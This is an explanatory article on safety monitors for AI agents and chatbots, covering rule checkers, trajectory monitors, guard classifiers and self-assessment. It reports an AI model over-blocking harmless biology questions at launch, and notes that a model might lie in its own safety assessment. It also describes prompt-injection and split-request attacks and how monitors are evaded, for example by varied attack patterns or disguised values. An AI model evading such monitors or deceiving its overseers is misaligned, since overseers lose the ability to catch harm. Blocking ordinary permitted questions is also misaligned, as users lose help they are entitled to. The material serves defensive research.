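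Suppose a household robot has to cook a meal, and there is flammable packaging on the stove. A safe plan is to remove the packaging, turn on the stove, heat the food and turn off the stove. If the robot swaps the first two steps, it may start a fire, even though the plan contains the same four actions. *Subtle Risks, Critical Failures* (2025), a study of language models that plan for robots, uses this hazard as an example of valid actions that become dangerous in the wrong order.

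The rule "always remove the packaging before turning on the stove" catches the swapped steps. A second rule, "never put packaging on the stove after turning it on", stops the robot from creating the same danger later. A third rule, G(on → F off), requires the robot to turn off the stove at some point after turning it on, so it catches a plan that leaves out the last step. The checker has the whole plan, so it can detect this omission before the robot starts.

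*SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used rules like these to check plans for 91 long household tasks in a simulated home. Its results now include models from 2026. Each language model received the safety rules and wrote five plans per task. Of GPT-5.5's valid plans, 89.9% broke no rule, and 86.9% were safe and achieved the goal. The corresponding figures were 96.5% and 88.8% for DeepSeek-V3.1, and 5.7% and 1.3% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

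Zhan and colleagues also compared their formal checker with a language model that judged runs in a second simulator. The judge passed 95% of the safe runs but missed nearly 83% of the unsafe ones, either by calling them safe or by naming the wrong hazard. When an agent revised its work, the share of safe runs rose 10.8% with the checker's feedback and 5.2% with the judge's. This comparison favors the checker somewhat, because the same formal rules measured the improvement.

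Someone still has to translate ordinary safety instructions into logic. When Zhan and colleagues used language models for this, GPT-5.5's formula matched the intended rule 71.4% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of the models, reached 84.5%. A plan may also leave out a detail that determines whether it is safe. For example, "Put the phone on the counter" looks safe, but the robot could put the phone next to running water.

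Many software agents can't write a complete plan in advance, because their next step depends on what they find in a file or on a web page. A monitor then has to follow the agent's *trajectory*, the sequence of its actions and their results, while the agent works.

### A three-part memory

Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, describe a monitor that reduces everything an agent has done to a state with three parts:

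- *Data exposure* is the most sensitive data the agent has accessed. The scale runs from none through public, internal and sensitive data to credentials, such as passwords.
- *Tool power* is the most powerful kind of tool the agent has used. The scale runs from reading through writing files and running code to using the network.
- *Reversibility* records whether the agent's latest action can be undone fully, partly or not at all.

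If the current state is (d, t, r) and the next action has the values (d′, t′, r′), the new state is (max(d, d′), max(t, t′), r′). Data exposure and tool power can therefore rise during a run but never fall, while reversibility takes the value of the latest action.

The scales have five, four and three values, which makes 60 possible states. Twelve rules, applied in order, assign each state a risk level of safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. For example, a run that involves both sensitive data and network use is critical. If the latest action is also irreversible, the run counts as violated. It stays violated because the agent can't undo an action such as sending an email.

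Applying the rules to an agent that reads customer records, writes a summary and emails it outside the company gives the following states.

| Step | Data exposure | Tool power | Reversibility of latest action | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | Reading | Full | Safe |
| Reads customer records | Sensitive | Reading | Full | Mild |
| Writes a summary to a file | Sensitive | Writing files | Full | Mild |
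| Emails the summary | Sensitive | Network | None | Violated |

Sending the email opens no new data, but the run counts as violated because the maximum has kept data exposure at "sensitive" since the first step. If the agent had emailed a greeting first and then read the records, the level would have been safe after the email and critical after the reading, but not violated.

By the time the level reaches "violated", the agent has already sent the email. To act earlier, the monitor must estimate what the agent is likely to do next. Dhodapkar and Pishori used a *Markov chain*, a model in which the chance of moving to each level depends only on the current level. They estimated those chances from 285 recorded runs. At each step, an agent at the mild level had a 74% chance of staying there, a 13% chance of moving to elevated and a 13% chance of moving straight to violated. From elevated, the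 chance of a violation at the next step was 7%.

These figures give the probability that an agent at the mild level commits a violation within two steps. It can commit one on the first step (0.13), stay at mild and commit one on the second (0.74 × 0.13), or move to elevated and commit one on the second (0.13 × 0.07). The total is about 0.24. For a longer horizon, the monitor puts all the chances into a table, or matrix, P. The probability of a violation within h steps from level i is the entry of Pʰ in row i and the column for "violated". For an agent at the mild level, the probability within five steps is 46.3%.

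That average hides large differences between tasks, so Dhodapkar and Pishori made a separate matrix for each type of task. In research and communication tasks, an agent at the mild level had an 85.1% chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging, the chance was below 5% from any starting level. In the example, the monitor could therefore raise a flag as soon as the agent read the customer records, two steps before the email. Depending on the settings, the monitor might then block the next action, add a warning to the agent's instructions or wait for a person to approve.

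### The test on 72 runs

Dhodapkar and Pishori compared their monitor with three others on 72 runs held out of the training data, 38 with a violation and 34 without.

| Monitor | What it remembers | Violations detected | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | Nothing | 44.7% | 55.9% |
| Language model judging each step | Nothing | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| Same judge with context | The last three actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |
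| SafetyDrift | The three-part state | 94.7% | 11.8% |

With three steps of context, the judge caught two more violations but also raised three more false alarms. SafetyDrift raised its alarm an average of 3.7 steps before the violation. It also needs very little computation, since each check only looks up a stored probability, while the judge took more than half a second per step.

The 11.8% false-positive rate comes from four false alarms in only 34 safe runs, and its 95% confidence interval extends from 5% to 27%. All the runs came from 40 invented tasks in a simulated environment. Most tasks ran about nine times, and Dhodapkar and Pishori say they split the runs by task type and outcome rather than by task, so the test set probably repeats tasks from the training set.

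A bigger problem is that rules similar to the monitor's own determined most of the violation labels, which could inflate the monitor's score. Those rules were based on which tool the agent used, not on what it wrote, so a run counted as a violation even if the agent removed every customer detail from a summary before emailing it. All 100 communication runs were labeled violations, and Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that some of the emails may have been harmless.

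A much cruder rule, flagging every data-handling and communication task whatever the agent did, would have done about as well. Based on the reported figures for all 357 runs, it would have caught 180 of 186 violations (97%) and wrongly flagged 20 of 171 safe runs (12%). The test therefore doesn't establish that the high score came from remembering the agent's steps rather than from knowing the type of task. Remembering earlier steps may still help a monitor choose when to step in, since the cruder rule would interrupt every such task at the start.

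### Rules written by people

In SafetyDrift, people wrote the risk rules and the data supplied the probabilities. AgentSpec, a rule language for agents, also relies on hand-written rules.

The chain detector in *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) keeps a session's history in memory and compares it with seven dangerous sequences, one of which ends in data theft. A match raises the risk level even if each step looks harmless on its own. AgentTrust as a whole gave the right verdict in 95.0% of 300 test scenarios, but many of those scenarios concern single commands, so the figure doesn't show how well the chain detector works.

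*MENTOR* (2026) applies temporal-logic rules to an agent's tool calls while the agent works. The rules can also require the agent to complete certain steps before it declares a task done, which covers some harms of omission. When the monitor blocks a call, the agent receives advice on which step must come first or which details to correct.

A rule about earlier steps is useful only if the record includes them. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested five general rules on recorded runs, each requiring approval before a certain kind of risky action, such as a deletion or payment. On AgentDojo, a widely used set of test tasks for agents, the rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs. The AgentDojo records contained no approvals, so "no payment without approval" flagged every payment, and a list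 of forbidden words would have given the same results.

More specific rules raised fewer false alarms. Kekatos and colleagues describe two banking runs in which the agent reads its inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the harmless run, the money goes to a supplier from the transaction history. In the other, it goes to an account that appears only in a malicious email. The payments look equally ordinary, so a monitor has to check whether the account appeared in the history. Requiring the account to appear there cut the share of harmless banking runs flagged from 44.0% to 24.0%, while detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. There were only 25 harmless banking runs, but results pooled across many models also showed fewer false alarms. The rule works only if outsiders can't tamper with the record, so the monitor has to verify where each entry came from.

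### Rules learned from runs or written for each task

Writing rules by hand requires someone to foresee each danger. Pro2Guard, as Dhodapkar and Pishori describe it, instead learns from recorded runs how an agent tends to move from one state to another, then calculates the probability of reaching an unsafe state and intervenes if that probability exceeds a set limit. SafetyDrift works similarly but uses a simpler calculation and separate models for different types of task.

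A monitor can also learn what normal work looks like and block everything else. Praetor, a system from Dang (2026), *Enforcing Benign Trajectories*, records which tools an agent uses in harmless runs, together with the three calls before each one. Suppose a customer-service agent always reads a ticket, writes a summary and then sends an email in those runs. Praetor would stop the agent from sending an email immediately after reading the ticket, because that sequence never occurred in the harmless runs.

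Dang tested Praetor on three kinds of structured work, including customer service. Attacks succeeded 2.2% of the time against Praetor, compared with 12.8% against Aegis, a filter that checks each call separately, and 79.0% with no filter. The difference was greatest for data theft over several steps, which succeeded in 35.0% of attempts against Aegis and in none of 3,000 against Praetor. Two of 100 harmless tasks failed because Praetor blocked a necessary call.

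Memory length affected both kinds of error. When Praetor remembered four earlier calls instead of three, the share of harmless tasks that failed rose to 3.2%, and with five it reached 7.1%. A longer memory splits the harmless runs into more distinct sequences, so more of them are too rare for Praetor to recognize as normal. Praetor also did worse with agents whose work varies more. Attacks succeeded 8.6% of the time against a travel planner and 12.6% against a research assistant.

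An assistant that handles any request may have no normal sequence of steps for a monitor to learn. *Sapien* addresses this by having a language model write new rules for each task. The model's only input is the user's request and the tool descriptions, so a malicious web page that the agent reads later can't influence the initial rules. If the user asks the agent to complete a to-do list on a web page, the first rule allows the agent only to fetch that page. The model writes the remaining rules after the agent has fetched the list.

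Sapien's developers assumed that an attacker had already taken control of the agent and tested whether the rules would still prevent the harm. On AgentDojo, Sapien blocked 93% to 95% of attacks, depending on the model, while a list of permitted tools blocked 83% to 87%. On Toolathlon, a set of longer tasks where the attacks mostly used tools that the agent needed anyway, Sapien blocked 64.6% and the list blocked 32.4%. Agents completed almost as many tasks with Sapien as without it, but the average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds instead of 548.

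### Labels that travel with the data

Another approach tracks where data came from instead of what the agent has done. The system attaches a label such as "private" to a customer record, and anything the agent produces from the record inherits the label. Any tool that sends data outside the company rejects material labeled private. In the earlier example, the summary inherits the label from the customer records, so the email doesn't go out. Unlike the rule "no Send after FileRead", this approach lets the agent read a file and then send an email that uses nothing private.

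CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, combines rules about where data may go with a plan that a language model writes in advance. *Sapien*, a paper on a rival system, describes CaMeL's plan as fixed, which limits it to tasks that the user can set out in a single request. Fides, another 2025 system, also tracks labels as an agent works.

According to Dang, labels like those in Fides strictly block the open theft of data over several steps if they are complete and correct. But they don't prevent harm that doesn't leak data, such as deleting an important file. They also require changes to the agent's software, whereas a monitor that checks tool calls can run beside it. And people have to decide in advance which sources are private or untrustworthy.

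### Unforeseen sequences and wrong labels

A set of rules may work well with one model and fail with another. In *Why Formal Monitors Fail*, Zhang (2026) derived eight sequence rules from attacks on agents that used GPT-4o mini. The rules caught 69% of attacks on that model and 75% on a DeepSeek model, but only 6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Zhang's explanation is that attacks on the first two models mostly followed the same pattern, while attacks on Gemini varied much more. If each rule covers one pattern, n rules can catch at most the combined share of the n most common patterns. For example, if 100 patterns are equally common, eight rules can catch at most 8% of attacks. Deriving new rules from the attacks on Gemini did not help.

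The limit applies only to narrow rules, since a broad one such as "no Send after FileRead" covers many patterns. But broad rules also block more harmless work. Zhang had already switched off two of the eight rules because they flagged more than 5% of harmless tasks. The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the formula makes it look, because Zhang measured variety only among the attacks that the monitor missed, and the comparison covers only eight models.

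Monitors that learn normal behavior have the opposite problem, because they may block harmless sequences they haven't seen before. When Dang replaced a fifth of an agent's tools, 24.0% of harmless tasks failed. Adding 350 human-approved sequences reduced this to 3.8%, but Dang estimates that approving them would take a person almost nine hours. Tests based on attacks may also miss dangers that arise without an attacker. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) includes failures of this kind, such as an agent skipping a required confirmation.

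Even a good rule fails if the monitor mislabels an action. Kekatos and colleagues sorted actions by looking for words in the names of tools. At first, their program treated "ack", short for "acknowledge", as a sign of approval, so it mistook tools for Slack, a messaging service, for approvals. Correcting this and a similar mistake raised detection of successful attacks from 61.6% to 70.1% and slightly reduced false alarms. The corrected program still fully matched a person's labels for only 47 of 54 tool names.

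SafetyDrift has a related weakness. It gives every use of a general command tool the same risk, whether the command lists the files in a folder or deletes them. More detailed labels would help, but the monitor would then have to inspect each command, which takes longer.

### Labels that only accumulate

A monitor that never clears its record of earlier steps can block ordinary work. Suppose an agent emails a greeting, reads a customer record and then permanently deletes a temporary file. Under SafetyDrift's rules, the deletion makes the run a violation because the state now combines sensitive data, network use and an irreversible action, even though the agent has sent nothing since it read the record. Any later email would also count as a violation, even one confirming a lunch booking.

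In SafetyDrift's model, every agent commits a violation if it runs for long enough. Dhodapkar and Pishori attribute this to the model's use of scores that never fall. This result follows from the model's design, so it isn't evidence that every real agent will cause harm.

Data labels can accumulate in the same way. A language model writes each reply using everything in its context, so a cautious system has to give the reply every label found there. After the agent reads one private record, it may be unable to send anything outside the company. Starting a new run for each task would clear the labels, but the agent would also lose information it still needs. A designer could instead let a trusted check remove the label from a summary that contains no personal details, but private data could get out if the check makes a mistake.

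The same difficulty affects monitors that add up small signs of danger. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that reads the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text. After each new message or tool result, the monitor measures how far those numbers have moved in a direction associated with harm and adds the result to a running total.

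In one set of tests, each run was mostly ordinary work with a small harmful part. Small movements from the ordinary work added up in the monitor's running total and hid the harmful ones, so the monitor caught only 7% to 40% of attacks, depending on the model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues then adjusted the measure to ignore movements typical of harmless work. Detection rose to 60% to 85%, with no false alarms in those tests. A running total is therefore more useful when ordinary work adds almost nothing to it.

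### Exact lists for the final details

Sequence rules can permit an agent to send an email now, but the email may still go to the wrong person. Dang's system therefore also checks the details of each call. For most text, it accepts values close in meaning to those in harmless runs.

In a simulation of 1,000 attempts at data theft, 986 broke the sequence rules. The other 14 followed a permitted sequence, but the checks on details stopped all of them. Fourteen is a small sample, and similarity in meaning is an imprecise test. When Dang tried 500 disguised values, 18% passed.

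Dang then required an exact match with an approved value in every field on a hand-written list of sensitive fields, such as file paths and database queries. When the list was complete, only 0.4% of the disguised values passed. When it was incomplete or out of date, 18% still passed. Dang concludes that exact matching "ultimately bears the final defensive load".

Exact matching is an item-level allowlist. It works here because the sequence rules already check the order of the steps, so it only has to check a single value, such as whether a file path is approved.

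Exact matching can also block harmless values. *Sapien* gives the example of a rule that required "London Luxury Hotel", the name in the user's request, when the hotel was listed in the database as "London Luxury". An exact list is also little use for text that an agent composes, such as the body of an email. More than 80% of the attacks that Sapien's rules failed to block depended on the meaning of text, usually text that the agent had written.

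## Classifiers that read the whole conversation

A language model can read a whole conversation or trajectory and judge its meaning, which a rule about the order of tool calls cannot do. Developers therefore don't have to write a separate rule for each dangerous sequence. They either prompt a general-purpose model to make this judgment or train a smaller one, often called a guard model, on labeled examples.

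### View, cadence and question

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define a monitor of this kind by three choices, two of which are its view and its *cadence*. The view may be the latest message, everything so far or a few extracts. The cadence is how often the monitor runs, which may be after every message, only after the agent's messages, or once at the end.

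The third choice is what the monitor scores. It can score whether the conversation points to something harmful (*content-framed*) or whether what the agent is doing now is harmful (*action-framed*).

A monitor that runs more often has more chances to stop harm in time, but also more chances to raise a false alarm. If each check had an independent 1% chance of flagging a harmless conversation, the chance that at least one of 20 checks would flag it is 18%. Checks on the same conversation tend to give the same result, so the real figure would be lower. Still, the false-positive rate per message can be very different from the rate per conversation.

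### Harmful content and harmful actions

Pramod and colleagues built about 6,200 transcripts of an AI agent working with a user and software tools. The transcripts cover two kinds of misuse. In a *split request*, a user divides a harmful goal into parts that each look harmless. In a *prompt injection*, the agent reads a harmful instruction in something such as an email and follows it as if it came from the user.

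They tested 17 monitor configurations. Each prompted monitor scored the agent's run from 1 to 10 as it unfolded and flagged it when the score reached a chosen threshold. One performance measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen harmful transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, counting ties as half. An AUC of 1 means every harmful transcript scores higher than every harmless one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

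The table shows four monitors that used the same language model, Gemma 4. "Caught" is the share of harmful transcripts a monitor flags when it is allowed to flag at most 10% of harmless ones.

| View | What the monitor judges | Split requests: AUC | Split requests: caught | Injections: AUC | Injections: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's current message | The agent's action | 0.90 | 78.4% | 0.92 | 81.5% |
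| Everything so far | The combined intent of the tasks | 0.96 | 95.6% | 0.52 | Cannot meet the 10% limit |
| Everything so far | The agent's current action | 0.95 | 94.3% | 0.99 | 99.7% |
| Extracts from everything so far | The extracts | 0.95 | 93.2% | 0.99 | 99.5% |

The content-framed monitor was the best of the four at recognizing split requests but did little better than chance on injections, because the harmless injection transcripts also contain the malicious instruction. The agent reads the instruction and ignores it in those transcripts, but a monitor that looks for harmful content still gives them a high score, as it does the harmful ones. Even at its least sensitive setting, this monitor flagged 63% of the harmless transcripts.

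When Pramod and colleagues asked the same model, with the same view, to rate only the agent's current action, its AUC rose from 0.52 to 0.99 on injections and fell by less than 0.01 on split requests.

More context also helped. Among monitors that judged the agent's action, those given everything so far caught about 16 percentage points more split requests and 18 points more injections than the one given only the current message. But context didn't make up for judging content instead of the action. On injections, the action monitor given only the current message did far better than the content monitor given everything.

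The narrow monitor did surprisingly well for a check with no memory, and one likely reason is that many messages were recognizably harmful on their own. Pramod and colleagues found that in many split-request transcripts, the agent did something plainly harmful several requests before the harmful goal became achievable. The agent's messages also usually included some of its reasoning, which may have mentioned earlier steps. The benchmark is therefore a weaker test of memory than it would be if every message looked harmless.

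### Flags that come too early

The AUC doesn't measure when a monitor raises its flag, so Pramod and colleagues also define a *harm window* that opens when the agent first commits to anything harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. In one transcript, the window runs from message 25 to message 68. A flag on message 1 would interrupt the agent before it had done anything wrong, and a flag on message 71 would be too late. The median window is ten messages long for split requests and two for injections.

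The action-framed monitor with the full view placed its first flag inside the window in 94.9% of harmful transcripts with injections, but in only 43.3% of those with split requests. On split requests, the monitor that used extracts did best, at 49.5%. The monitor that saw only the current message reached 33.4%, twice the content-framed monitor's 16.6%.

Almost all the badly timed flags were early. Many fell on preparatory steps that did no harm themselves, and the content-framed monitor often flagged the user's message just before the agent acted on it. Accepting flags up to four messages early raised the scores by 14 to 27 percentage points, depending on the monitor.

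An early flag still prevents the harm if it stops the run automatically. But if it goes to a human reviewer, the reviewer may see only innocent preparation and let the agent continue. The benchmark is strict and gives no credit in either case.

Monitors also flagged agents that refused. Pramod and colleagues copied the harmful split-request transcripts but changed them so that the agent refuses at the first harmful step. On most models, action-framed monitors flagged 28% to 48% of these copies. These flags are false alarms if the monitor is meant to stop harmful actions, but they could help a company find users who keep trying to misuse the agent.

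Gemma 4 wrote all the agent's messages and simulated the tools, so real transcripts may look different. Language models also marked where the harm began in the split-request transcripts. When two models marked the same 40 transcripts, they chose the same message 67.5% of the time, so some of the poor timing may reflect uncertainty about where the harm began.

### Guard models on finished runs

Judging a finished run should be easier, because the monitor has all the evidence and doesn't have to decide when to step in. In *ATBench*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1,000 artificial agent transcripts, 497 of them unsafe. In some, a danger that enters early takes effect only several turns later. Five people reviewed the labels.

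GPT-5.4 caught 87.1% of the unsafe runs, but its other scores imply that it flagged about 40% of the safe ones. Gemini 3 Flash caught 71.0% and flagged about 18% of the safe runs. AgentDoG, a small model trained to judge agents, caught 88.9% but flagged about 60%. The safe runs are deliberately difficult, since many are unsafe runs changed so that the agent handles the danger correctly. False-positive rates on ordinary work should be lower, and newer models may do better.

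Two guard models built to moderate chat did far worse. LlamaGuard 3 caught 3.8% of the unsafe runs and Qwen3-Guard caught 0.4%. Giving a complete transcript to a model trained to detect harmful messages helps little, because an unsafe run may not contain any.

Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to review an invoice. The agent pays it, sending the right amount to the right supplier. Nothing in the payment looks wrong, but the user authorized only a review.

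To isolate this kind of error, Jiao and Anderson compared pairs of transcripts with identical messages and final actions. Only the description of the agent's tool differed, which made the action safe in one transcript and unsafe in the other. Three guard models did no better than chance at giving the unsafe transcript the higher score. But a simple formula applied to the numbers the models computed internally while processing the text ranked the pairs correctly up to 94% of the time, so those numbers did contain the difference.

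Jiao and Anderson therefore built TACIT, a detector that reads a model's internal numbers instead of prompting it for a verdict. They scored it by macro-F1, which penalizes both missed harms and false alarms and weights the safe and unsafe classes equally. Across six benchmarks, TACIT averaged 86.2, against 62.3 for the best openly available guard they tested.

Most of that lead disappeared when TACIT was tested on a benchmark it had not trained on. Its average fell to 65.7, against 61.1 for the best guard, and its score on ATBench fell from 94.5 to 58.7. Much of what TACIT learned must therefore have been specific to how each benchmark presents danger, and a company's own traffic would also be unfamiliar to it.

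### Reading the reply with the question

Classifiers that work on live traffic must also use little compute and rarely refuse harmless requests. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, trained to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, checked the user's message and the model's reply separately.

Checking the user's messages and the model's reply separately misses harm that depends on both. "Yes, once a day" is safe advice for many medicines but dangerous for low-dose methotrexate, and a classifier that reads only the reply can't distinguish these cases because only the user's question names the medicine. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two checks with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the reply together with the conversation that led to it.

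People then tried to get past each system. They found 13 serious failures in 695,000 attempts against the old system and two in 226,000 against the new one, so the rate fell by about half, though two failures are too few for a precise estimate. The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run.

To reduce compute, Cunningham and colleagues used a *cascade*, in which a small classifier reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier for the final decision. The small classifier uses about a third as much compute per exchange and passes on about 10% of exchanges, so the cascade uses about 43% as much compute as running the larger classifier on everything (0.33 + 0.10). With other improvements, the whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the original exchange classifier.

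A cascade also reduces false alarms. If the first stage sends 10% of harmless exchanges to the second, and the second flags 0.5% of those, the system refuses only 0.05% of harmless exchanges. But the second stage can't recover anything the first one misses. If the first stage catches 95% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 90% of those, the cascade catches 85.5%. The first stage therefore needs to read the whole conversation too, because a word list would discard cases that only the second stage could recognize.

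In the final version, the first stage is a *probe*, a simple formula applied to numbers that the chatbot already computes while writing its reply. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the original classifiers added 23.7% to computing costs and 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on harmless requests. The final system adds about 1% to costs and refuses 0.05% of harmless requests. It looks for a narrow set of dangers, so these figures don't show that a classifier for every kind of harm would be as cheap or as accurate.

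A company may also accept many more false alarms when it fears the harm enough. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that, at launch, the company blocked Claude Fable 5 from answering almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that even "What is protein?" triggered the switch, although the same question later got a normal answer.

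### Deciding before the end

Chatbots usually *stream* their replies, showing each part as the model writes it, so a live monitor must judge unfinished text. It can catch a forbidden word this way, but it can confirm that a warning is missing only when the reply is complete, after the user has already read it.

Unless the developer holds back the whole reply for a final check, the monitor has to assess the text as it appears and estimate how it will continue. Cunningham and colleagues' classifier does this, and it reevaluates the exchange as each new batch of text arrives.

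Training such a classifier is difficult because the labels describe whole exchanges, while the classifier has to decide at every *token* (a word or piece of a word). The simplest method would label every token in a harmful exchange as harmful, including an innocent greeting at the start, so the classifier would learn to flag greetings.

For the probe, Cunningham and colleagues made two changes. The first smooths the scores during training. If zₜ is the score at token t, the training uses the average over the last M tokens:

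z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / M, where m = M

One unusual token therefore can't make the whole exchange look harmful. The second change gives more weight to the tokens that best reveal the harm, so the probe can learn to rate an opening as harmless even if the exchange later becomes harmful. The average covers only a few tokens, but the probe still uses information from before them because the chatbot computes each token's numbers from all the earlier text.

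Agent monitors face the same problem over longer periods. *TRACES* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a monitor to estimate, after each step, whether a run would eventually become unsafe. The labels covered only complete runs, so the training gave little weight to the early steps of unsafe runs, which contain little evidence of what will follow.

On ATBench transcripts, TRACES flagged 47.5% of unsafe runs before the agent had finished, compared with 54.5% for the best version of AgentDoG and 1.0% for LlamaGuard 3. But Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, reached 53.7% by labeling every run unsafe, so a monitor can easily achieve a high early-detection rate if false alarms are ignored.

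Li, Li and colleagues therefore also measured how well each monitor's scores separated unsafe runs from safe ones while the runs were still in progress. On this measure, where 50 is chance, Qwen3-4B scored exactly 50, GPT-5.2 scored 55.0, the better version of AgentDoG scored 62.9 and TRACES scored 82.2. TRACES's scores were much better at predicting which runs would turn out unsafe, even though it still failed to flag more than half of the unsafe runs before they ended.

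A monitor for agents can also check a proposed action before it takes effect. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small guard to do this, using groups of transcripts with the same beginning. At the risky step, the agent acts unsafely in one version, refuses in another and finds a safe alternative in a third. Because the earlier history is the same in each version, the guard has to judge the action itself. Zheng and colleagues also included harmless runs with the same tools so that the guard would not learn to treat a tool as dangerous in itself.

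StepGuard correctly classified 84.8% of individual actions, averaged over two benchmarks, and 83.0% of finished runs, averaged over three. A classifier can be much more accurate on one than the other. AgentDoG correctly classified 74.1% of finished runs but only 52.5% of individual actions.

In two simulated environments, StepGuard reduced successful attacks by 77.3% on average, while the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed fell by 2.8 percentage points. Checking before the action avoids the worst timing problem, but it misses actions that look reasonable at the time and become harmful only because of what the agent does later.

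### A model that assesses its own conversations

A company can also let the conversation proceed and review it afterward. In October 2026, Anthropic described a method called *self-assessment*. After Claude replies, the system adds a short hidden instruction to assess the conversation. Claude then states whether the user may have asked for something harmful, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation. Recording refusals separately avoids the confusion in the Oxford benchmark between a harmful request and a harmful action.

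*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on Claude Fable 5, its method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful. It flags 94% of those that the stronger classifier rates as high priority, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

These figures compare self-assessment with a stronger classifier, so they measure agreement between the two rather than the share of all harmful conversations caught. If the stronger classifier finds 90% of harmful conversations, and self-assessment finds none of the others, the true detection rate is about 70% (0.78 × 0.90). Self-assessment may also catch some that the stronger classifier misses, but the comparison would count those as false positives. Zhang, Xia and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

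The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* that Claude learned to write these assessments from examples by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Claude may therefore share that model's blind spots. But when the researchers removed all examples of cyberattacks or fraud from the training data, detection of those harms hardly fell. In a test of four model sizes, the detection rate rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest, again at a 1% false-positive rate.

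O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that the method relies on the model to assess the answer it has just given. If a user has persuaded Claude that a harmful request is acceptable, the same persuasion may affect its assessment. A separate model may understand the conversation less well but has not taken part in it. O'Shei expects companies to combine self-assessment with fixed controls that a model can't bypass by arguing. The problem would be worse if a future model deliberately deceived its users, because it could also lie in its assessment.

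Self-assessment also worked poorly as a live block. 凤凰网 reports that blocking flagged requests immediately only reduced attackers' success rate from 79% to 54%, because attackers could tell from each refusal that they had been detected. Anthropic instead uses the flags to find conversations and accounts for staff to investigate. This keeps users from learning that they were flagged, but can't undo harm from a reply they have already received.

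### Seventy-eight true flags among ten thousand

A monitor with a low false-positive rate can still raise mostly false flags when harm is rare, as in the search for methotrexate errors. Suppose 100 conversations in every million are harmful. A monitor that catches 78% of them raises 78 true flags. If it also flags 1% of the other 999,900 conversations, it adds 9,999 false flags, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. At two minutes per flag, a person would need 336 hours to review them all.

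The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common the harm is. With 10,000 harmful conversations in a million, the same monitor would raise 7,800 true flags and 9,900 false ones, so 44% of its flags would be correct. A company that counts every minor breach of its rules as harmful will therefore get a higher share of correct flags than one that looks only for rare disasters.

Lowering the false-positive rate also helps. At 0.05%, the rate of Anthropic's final exchange system, the monitor would raise about 500 false flags. If it still caught 78 of the 100 harmful conversations, about one flag in seven would be correct, though a stricter threshold usually misses more harmful conversations. At the 10% rate that Pramod and colleagues allowed in their benchmark, it would raise about 100,000 false flags, so a monitor that does well on that benchmark could still be unusable on ordinary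 traffic.

The company can also rank the flags by urgency or pass them to the stronger classifier, which would then have to read only about 1% of all conversations. But if the stronger classifier wrongly flags even 0.1% of harmless conversations, it flags about 1,000 of them, ten times the assumed number of harmful ones. The 78% agreement would then mostly show that both classifiers tend to make the same mistakes.

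### The price of a longer view

Rereading the whole conversation after each message takes more compute as the conversation grows. For a conversation of 50 messages with 200 tokens each, a monitor that reads each message once processes 10,000 tokens. A monitor that rereads the whole conversation after each message processes 200 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 255,000 tokens, about 25 times as many.

Claude has already processed the conversation in order to reply, so if the system stores those results, self-assessment can reuse them and needs only a short instruction and a short answer. 凤凰网 reports that this adds less than 2% extra computation. A separate monitor has to process the conversation itself at least once.

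Reading more of the conversation can also make harm harder to notice, because the few messages that matter are surrounded by ordinary ones. Pramod and colleagues cite earlier research in which monitors often did better when they were given less to read. Their own monitor that used extracts made one model call to pick out relevant passages and a second to score them. It timed its flags best on split requests, but on injections its share of well-timed flags was 90.0%, lower than that of the action-framed monitor that read everything. It also required two model calls for every message from the agent.

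The second call can judge only the passages that the first call selects. If the first call leaves out a harmless-looking step that makes a later one dangerous, the second call can't detect the connection. Current benchmarks provide little evidence of how often this happens in long runs. ATBench transcripts average nine turns and just under 4,000 tokens, while an agent on a large software project may work for hours.

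## Harm spread over long conversations, sessions and accounts

A person can talk to a chatbot for months, start a new chat every day and come back under another account. A classifier that reads one whole chat is then still an item-level filter, because each chat is only one item in the person's interactions with the chatbot.

### Seven months of messages

According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". ChatGPT might correctly refer someone to a crisis line when they first mention suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules. OpenAI says this happens because parts of the model's safety training may weaken as a conversation grows. This differs from the problem of checking too little text at once, since the model may have the earlier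 messages in its context and still respond worse.

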